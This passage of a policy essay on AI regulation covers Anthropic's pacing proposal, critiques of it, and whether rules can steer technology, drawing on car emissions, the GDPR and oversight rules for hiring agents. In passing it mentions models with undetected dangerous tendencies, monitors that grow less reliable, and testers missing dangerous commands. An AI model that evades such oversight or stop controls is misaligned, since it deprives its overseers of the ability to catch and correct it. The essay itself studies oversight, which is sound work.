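Under these rules, oversight applies to the developer rather than to each action of the model. The waiting period comes closest to human oversight in the sense of Article 14, because it gives people time to study a model before it helps build its successor. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the aim is to "make sure humans stay in the loop of AI development". Whether 60 days is enough depends on how long it takes to find a dangerous tendency, and some of the summer's incidents went unnoticed for months.

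OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). The proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, as a geometric average, and lower is better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The objection seems right for agents, because two models could predict text equally well even if one had far more training in using tools and working unsupervised for days.

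Some members of Congress want simpler rules. Representative Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic can turn off its models and agents "now and in the future", according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). That would be a stop button for the model itself that an authority could test, at least for models that run only on a company's own servers. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers a ban or a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

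### Regulatory capture, and oversight that cannot scale

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that established companies want rules they can afford to follow and their rivals can't. Anthropic does have an interest here, because the plan comes with a call for tighter export controls on China, which would hold back some of its competitors.

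The charge is weaker when it concerns small American companies. According to The Decoder, an earlier Anthropic framework would have covered only developers that train with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with 20 customers would fall far below those thresholds. The November outline would also let states pass stricter rules and leave companies liable for harm even when they comply, terms that a company seeking protection would be unlikely to request. The proposed wait is also much longer than the 14 days that Anthropic plans to try on itself. Legislators can address the remaining concern by choosing the thresholds and evaluators themselves.

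Other critics think the plan asks too little. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful operation can make the risks very small. If that claim is wrong, evaluators and waiting periods only oversee the development of a system that nobody can supervise. The evidence on monitoring lends this objection some support, since the tools the plan depends on are getting less reliable as models improve.

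A more basic objection is that oversight cannot scale, because people work at a fixed speed while agents keep getting faster and more numerous. This is close to proven for approving individual actions, since the testers missed most of the dangerous commands and missed more as they went on. The objection is less convincing for decisions that people make once for many actions. One manager can't read everything a thousand hiring agents write in a day, but she can decide that none of them may reject an applicant and have the software enforce that rule.

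Such limits cost money. Gardhouse and colleagues note that effective oversight can undermine the reason for buying an agent, its ability to work by itself. An employer whose agents are not allowed to reject applicants has to pay recruiters to do it. For serious, irreversible actions, the law may have to accept that cost and require that agents be unable to take them.

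## Can regulation steer what technology gets built?

A law that barred AI hiring agents from rejecting applicants on their own could make it profitable for vendors to build software that helps recruiters review rejections faster and better.

A rule can slow development, as when a vendor spends four months on documentation before releasing a tool it would have built anyway. It can stop a product, which is the aim of the EU's ban on nudification apps. It can also redirect engineers to build something else. A single rule often does all three, which makes the evidence hard to interpret. If fewer products appear after a law takes effect, the count alone doesn't show whether engineers gave up or moved to something better.

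### How a rule changes which project pays

The economist Daron Acemoglu did much to develop the theory of directed technical change, which assumes that companies choose research projects largely by expected profit. A rule that changes what customers will buy, or what a company may sell, can therefore change which project the company picks, even if its research budget stays the same.

Suppose a vendor has €2 million for one project. It can build a faster ranking model, which would bring in €5 million, €3.2 million of it from the EU. Or it can build a tool that helps recruiters spot wrong rankings, which would bring in €3 million. The table shows each project's profit in four invented situations.

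| Situation | Faster ranking | Better review | What the vendor builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | €3m | €1m | Faster ranking |
| No EU sales unless recruiters catch most planted errors | −€0.2m | €2.5m | Better review |
| The same rule, but the test costs €3m | −€0.2m | −€0.5m | Neither |
| A €200,000 report is enough | €2.8m | €0.8m | Faster ranking |

In the second row, the rule redirects the research because the vendor can sell the faster model only outside the EU, while demand from employers who need a lawful tool raises the review project's revenue to €4.5 million. In the third row, the cost of a test stops the research. In the last row, the vendor writes a report but builds the same thing it would have built without the rule.

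In this theory, a field that is ahead also tends to stay ahead, because researchers build on earlier work in their own field. If experience with the first review tool raised the second tool's revenue to €5.5 million, the vendor would keep building review tools even after a repeal. In a 2012 model of clean and dirty energy, Acemoglu and colleagues found that a temporary policy can be enough to change the direction of research when one technology can easily replace the other, and that waiting makes the change slower and more expensive.

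The arithmetic holds only if the regulator can tell a good review tool from a bad one. If the regulator can't, the result in the fourth row is likely.

### Steering before anyone knows the effects

Acting early has its own problem, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, quote his summary that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. An employer can easily switch hiring tools in the first year of using one, but switching is harder once it has halved its recruiting staff because the tool is so quick.

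Eguiluz and colleagues argue that the AI Act deals with the dilemma by setting duties early and keeping them adaptable, for example through "sandboxes" in which companies test systems under a regulator's supervision. They think good regulation is a foundation for innovation, and cite aviation as an example. In 1959, a passenger in the United States or Canada had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure, compared with 1 in 29 million recently. Safety rules multiplied over those decades, but engines, radar and weather forecasting also improved, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from the rules.

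Collingridge thought the dilemma could be addressed. One way is to keep a technology easy to change while people are still learning about it. This is a good argument for oversight features such as logs and stop controls, which are useful even if nobody yet knows what will go wrong. It is a weaker argument for detailed rules on how recruiters must review a ranking, because those rules rest on a guess about which kind of review works.

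### Cleaner cars

Technology-forcing regulation demands performance that existing technology cannot deliver, or cannot deliver at an acceptable cost. The best-known case is the regulation of car exhaust in the United States. In the 1950s Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, wanted to require emission control devices on cars. According to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), the county's lawyers answered that such a rule would be void until "a satisfactory device is perfected and available on the market". Carmakers had little reason to perfect one. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Phil Myers, president of the Society for Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that buyers would not pay more for a cleaner car.

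In 1970 Congress required carmakers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons by 90% by 1975. It did not know how they would do this, and it let them use any technology. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor, accepted that the law might require industry to do what seemed impossible at the time.

The carmakers did not meet the full demand on schedule. The law let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the standards for a year if companies could not comply, and the agency held hearings between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to do so. Vinsel explains in *Establishing the State of the Art* that the agency had trouble finding out what was possible because a legal settlement had barred the carmakers since 1969 from sharing research on emissions controls with each other. Congress and the agency delayed the final standards, and Congress rewrote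 them in 1977, according to the trade association MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*.

Even so, the cars changed quickly. No new American car had a catalytic converter in the 1974 model year, and more than 80% had one in 1975. These converters turned carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into less harmful gases. By 1981, 69% of new cars used a group of technologies that included the three-way catalyst, which also controls nitrogen oxides. Resilience's *How California's war on smog* (2026) reports that today's cars are 99% cleaner than those of 1970.

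The evidence that the law caused the change is strong, although we can't observe what would have happened without it. The share of new cars with the device rose from zero to 80% in the year the tighter standards began, and customers were not asking for it. Congress forced companies to finish and install a promising technology, which doesn't show that legislators can order any invention they like. The National Research Council's definition of technology forcing includes only technologies that have already worked in an experiment or pilot. The example also doesn't show that a 90% cut was the right target, or that the benefits of each further cut exceeded the cost.

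The emission controls on cars built between 1968 and 1974 made the cars drive worse and burn more fuel, which encouraged people to tamper with the controls. Recruiters would probably find ways around a slow review screen too. Catalysts also needed unleaded petrol, because lead made them less effective, so regulating carmakers alone would not have worked. Similarly, a review tool works only if recruiters have enough time to use it, which its vendor does not control.

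In an earlier, less successful case from the mid-1960s, independent companies had developed exhaust devices that made a Californian standard enforceable. The carmakers then announced engine modifications that made the devices unnecessary, and the independent developers left the market, according to MIT OpenCourseWare. A company that specialises in oversight software could have to do the same if vendors can satisfy the law with a minimal screen of their own.

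### The apps that disappeared

The evidence on the GDPR is much harder to interpret. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store around May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, which suggests that some of the missing apps would have found users. In a model based on these figures, the long-run loss to consumers is about a third of the benefit they got from apps, before counting any benefit from privacy.

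One way to check the GDPR's effect is to compare apps from inside and outside the EU. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store. In six countries outside the EU, the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the GDPR affected apps worldwide, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. But a cause unrelated to the GDPR could produce the same pattern.

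Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) suggest that cause may have been Google's removal of outdated apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and it then carried out the first large removal of apps in the store's ten-year history. Nearly 117,000 apps disappeared in a single day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store showed no comparable drop.

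Janßen and colleagues point out that apps that asked for sensitive data were more likely to leave Google Play within a quarter (29.7%, against 15.6% of other apps), and that the departing apps had received few updates. The GDPR could explain both facts, but Google's clear-out could explain them about as well, because Google was removing outdated apps and had begun to remove apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy.

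The fall in new apps is better evidence of the GDPR's effect, because entry had also halved in Apple's store by late 2018, which Google's clear-out can't explain. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The GDPR therefore probably stopped some products, but nobody can say with confidence that it was responsible for the whole third of apps that left.

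A study of drug companies uses a better comparison, between those that had relied heavily on trial sites in the EU and those that had not. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *GDPR is worse than you had thought* (2025), the first group started fewer clinical trials after the GDPR, enrolled fewer patients and used fewer sites. The regulation appears to have slowed clinical research, and patients waiting for treatments lose most.

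### Did privacy technology get better?

The GDPR was also meant to make technology more respectful of privacy. The share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission fell from about half before the GDPR to about 44% afterwards, but it was already falling before then. When Janßen and colleagues adjust for that trend, the drop linked to the GDPR shrinks from 6.5 percentage points to 2.3.

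*Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) provides more direct evidence that regulation can redirect innovation. It sorts AI patents from 57 countries by how much data each technique needs. After the GDPR, applicants with more exposure to EU markets filed more patents for data-saving techniques and fewer for data-intensive ones than before. The theory predicts this shift, since the law made data more expensive to use. The paper also finds that the GDPR appears to have reduced overall AI patenting in the EU and strengthened established companies.

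Patent counts can give very different impressions depending on which patents a researcher counts. In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) compared patents for computer security and cryptography before and after 2018. The number of patents grew by 22.6% in the EU and 47.4% in the United States, which suggests that the GDPR held Europe back. But the number with applicants or inventors from several countries, which tend to be more valuable, grew by 70.9% in the EU and 44.2% in the United States. A comparison of the EU with a weighted mix of other countries found a small European shortfall that could easily be due to chance. Companies also develop cryptography for banking and defence, so none of these figures measures privacy technology alone.

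Martin and von Grafenstein, in *Innovation and the GDPR*, reviewed the research expecting to find little effect, but concluded that the law has significantly harmed innovation on balance. They also report that patents for privacy-protecting technology rose while the total number of patents stayed the same, another sign that the law redirected innovation. The GDPR gave rise to a new compliance software industry, though much of it is in America. This software tracks consents, maps where data are stored and documents compliance. Some of it gives people real control over their data, but some mainly produces records for inspectors.

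The results may be modest partly because the law gives companies little credit for better technology. The Lisbon Council's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2026) notes that a proposed EU reform still doesn't recognise specific technical solutions and leaves it unclear when protected data stop counting as personal. A company that invests in a new way to analyse data without exposing anyone therefore can't be sure that this will reduce its legal duties.

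### Should governments try to steer at all?

In the 1990s the business scholar Michael Porter argued that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovate in ways that partly or fully offset the cost of compliance. Tomić and Dragičević report some support for the weaker claim that regulation prompts innovation, but the stronger claim that it makes companies more competitive remains contested. Sceptics ask why companies would need a law to make them do something profitable.

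A German study shows how hard the question is to settle. Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2022) found that the GDPR stimulated additional innovation but shifted it away from radical new products. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, sales of products new only to the company rose by 1.8%, while sales of products new to the market fell by 0.9%. The study's explanation, which resembles Porter's, is that companies had to reorganise their data and found improvements in the process. Martin and von Grafenstein suspect that many of these "innovations" were existing products altered to comply with the law, which would explain why the companies still complained. Their explanation seems at least as likely as the study's.

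Others want to steer AI for the sake of workers. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that technology has no fixed path and that companies put too much effort into replacing people and too little into making them more useful. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz work out when it makes sense to favour innovations that raise demand for labour. They conclude that steering is more valuable where taxes and benefits poorly compensate people who lose out, but that governments should rely more on redistributing income if machines eventually make most labour nearly worthless.

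An oversight duty favors the kind of technology Acemoglu and Johnson want, because it makes software that works with a person more valuable than software that works without one. But it could also create jobs of a kind they don't want, in which people press "approve" all day. A regulator would struggle to tell helpful tools from replacements in advance. One employer might use ranking software to give its recruiters time to talk to applicants, while another might use the same software to dismiss half its recruiters.

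The best argument against steering technology through regulation is that regulators know less than the companies they regulate. The EPA had to judge what carmakers could achieve, when the carmakers knew far more and had an interest in saying the goal was impossible. With AI, the regulator's information also goes out of date within months. A rule that sets a result and leaves the method open reduces the problem, but someone still has to choose a result that is both demanding and achievable.

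Critics also warn that companies will leave. *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (EPICENTER, 2025) reports that 40 of 147 "unicorns" (start-ups worth over a billion dollars) founded in the EU have moved abroad, mostly to the United States. The figure doesn't show why they moved. Tomić and Dragičević compared 33 countries and attributed only about 2% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States to regulation, and far more to fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding. But they measured regulation with a general index of market rules, which could miss the burden of a law like the GDPR.

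### When EU rules spread abroad

Leaving the EU may not free a company from EU rules. In 2012, the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" to describe companies following EU rules everywhere. They do this because the EU market is too large to give up and a single version of a product is easier than several, according to Silicon Continent. If an oversight duty spread this way, it could influence how software is built worldwide and protect applicants in countries with no such law.

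How far a rule spreads beyond its jurisdiction depends largely on how much it costs to maintain two versions of a product. A carmaker saves money by building one engine for all markets. A software vendor can add a screen for human review and turn it on in France and off in Texas at almost no cost. But if the vendor trains a model to give reasons that a recruiter can check, training a second model without that ability would cost money and gain little. Oversight duties are therefore more likely to spread when they change the underlying model than when they only add a feature to the interface.

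The evidence on GDPR's influence outside the EU is also mixed. Janßen and colleagues confirmed that apps which left the German version of Google's store also left its non-EU versions, but the same pattern would appear if Google had removed apps worldwide. Frey and colleagues found that EU-based firms accounted for most of the shift towards data-saving AI, so GDPR apparently influenced foreign companies much less.

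### An oversight rule that would force better tools

The American car rules set a numerical standard, a deadline and a test that anyone with the equipment could repeat. Regulators also tested cars already on the road and could order a recall at the manufacturer's expense. The AI Act's oversight duty has a deadline, and authorities can enforce it by withdrawing a product, but it has no numerical standard and, so far, no agreed test.

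A technology-forcing rule might start from the earlier example of 1,000 decisions with 50 errors, where a careful reviewer needed 100 hours to reduce the errors to 29.5. The law could require that, by a set date, no more than 10 errors remain after 20 hours of review. At six minutes per case, reviewers could check only 200 cases in that time, so the software would have to flag the cases most likely to be wrong. If the flagged cases contained 48 of the 50 errors, and reviewers caught 90% of those while overturning 1% of the correct outputs among them, about 8 errors would remain. If reviewers caught only 60%, as today's careful reviewer does, about 23 would remain. To meet the limit, the vendor would need both better alerts and a clearer way to show reviewers what is wrong.

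A vendor could also pass by making the tool more accurate, so that it started with only 10 errors. Applicants would be better off, but the vendor would have learned nothing about oversight. A legislature that wants to improve oversight itself would need a separate test with planted errors, which a more accurate ranking model wouldn't help the vendor pass.

The number should also be based on something that has already worked on a small scale, as the catalyst had. In the Los Angeles debt study, law students with an AI assistant caught nearly all the excessive claims, which would support a demanding standard for checking documents. No comparable result exists for judging which of two decent applicants would do a job better, and a forcing rule there would probably produce either a fake test or no products.

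Harmonised standards may discourage vendors from improving on current practice. Once a committee has written current good practice into a standard, a vendor that meets it has the presumption of conformity and gains little in law by doing better. European car policy once worked in a similar way. According to the National Research Council, Europe required new emissions technology only after it had succeeded in the American market. The EU's new ban on systems that produce intimate images without consent is more demanding in this respect, because safeguards are measured against the state of the art. Legislators could tie oversight requirements to the best catch rate that any vendor has shown in an independent test, and give vendors a few years' notice.

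There is little evidence that the AI Act has begun to improve oversight tools, and no published study appears to have measured this. Tomić and Dragičević report that AI patents grew faster in the EU than in the United States around the time of the Act. However, their "after" period is only 2021, the year the Commission proposed the Act, and the patents cover machine learning in general rather than oversight tools specifically. They also argue that companies respond more to the build-up of policy over several years than to the date a law takes effect. A running total of EU policy documents predicted the number of privacy patents better than the GDPR's start date did. But a running total can only rise, and the number of patents was also rising, so this is weak support for their argument.

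If companies respond early, some sign of better oversight tools should appear before the high-risk duties apply in December 2027, although their postponement has given vendors reason to doubt the new date. Spain's forced-error mode is a promising design, but it is only a recommendation. One of the clearest recent improvements, Anthropic's automated check on dangerous commands, came from a company whose own customers lose files when an agent makes a mistake. Hiring vendors have much less reason to build such a check for applicants, who are not their customers.

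### Buying, funding and pricing

A government can also steer what gets built by paying for it. Suppose a group of city councils promises to spend €2.5 million on the first hiring tool whose reviewers pass the planted-error test. In the earlier example, this raises the profit from the review project from €1 million to €3.5 million, above the €3 million from faster ranking. The vendor switches to the review project without any ban, and a vendor that isn't interested loses nothing. The councils pay only if a tool passes the test, but taxpayers bear the cost, and private employers can go on buying the cheaper tool.

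The EU could also influence what gets built through its planned AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres built with public support. Without conditions, developers would use the computing power for what they already want to build, which is mostly more capable models. The EU could reserve some of it for research on oversight, or give cheaper access to developers who let outsiders test how well people can supervise their systems. Such conditions would affect only companies that need the subsidy, and the largest American developers have their own data centres.

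Charging companies for the harm they cause leaves them the most freedom. Tomić and Dragičević cite research in which carbon pricing shifted patenting from combustion engines to cleaner technology. Liability could similarly influence the design of hiring tools if vendors had to pay for wrongful rejections. But wrongful rejections are harder to establish than carbon dioxide emissions, which sensors can measure, because few rejected applicants can prove that they should have got the job.

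Regulation and public investment may work better together. Tomić and Dragičević point out that the GDPR came without a matching public investment programme, while the European Green Deal, the EU's climate programme, came with a €1 trillion investment plan. Green technology patents then grew by 20.2% in the EU and 3.2% in the United States. But they grew by 24.7% in the rest of the world, and Europe was already unusually strong in the field, so the Green Deal may have mostly reinforced an existing lead.

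Public buyers could pay for the first oversight tools that pass a demanding test, and the legislature could make the test compulsory once two or three vendors have passed it. The regulator would then know that the standard is achievable, which the EPA did not know in 1970. The drawback is delay, because applicants would keep facing the older tools until a vendor succeeded.
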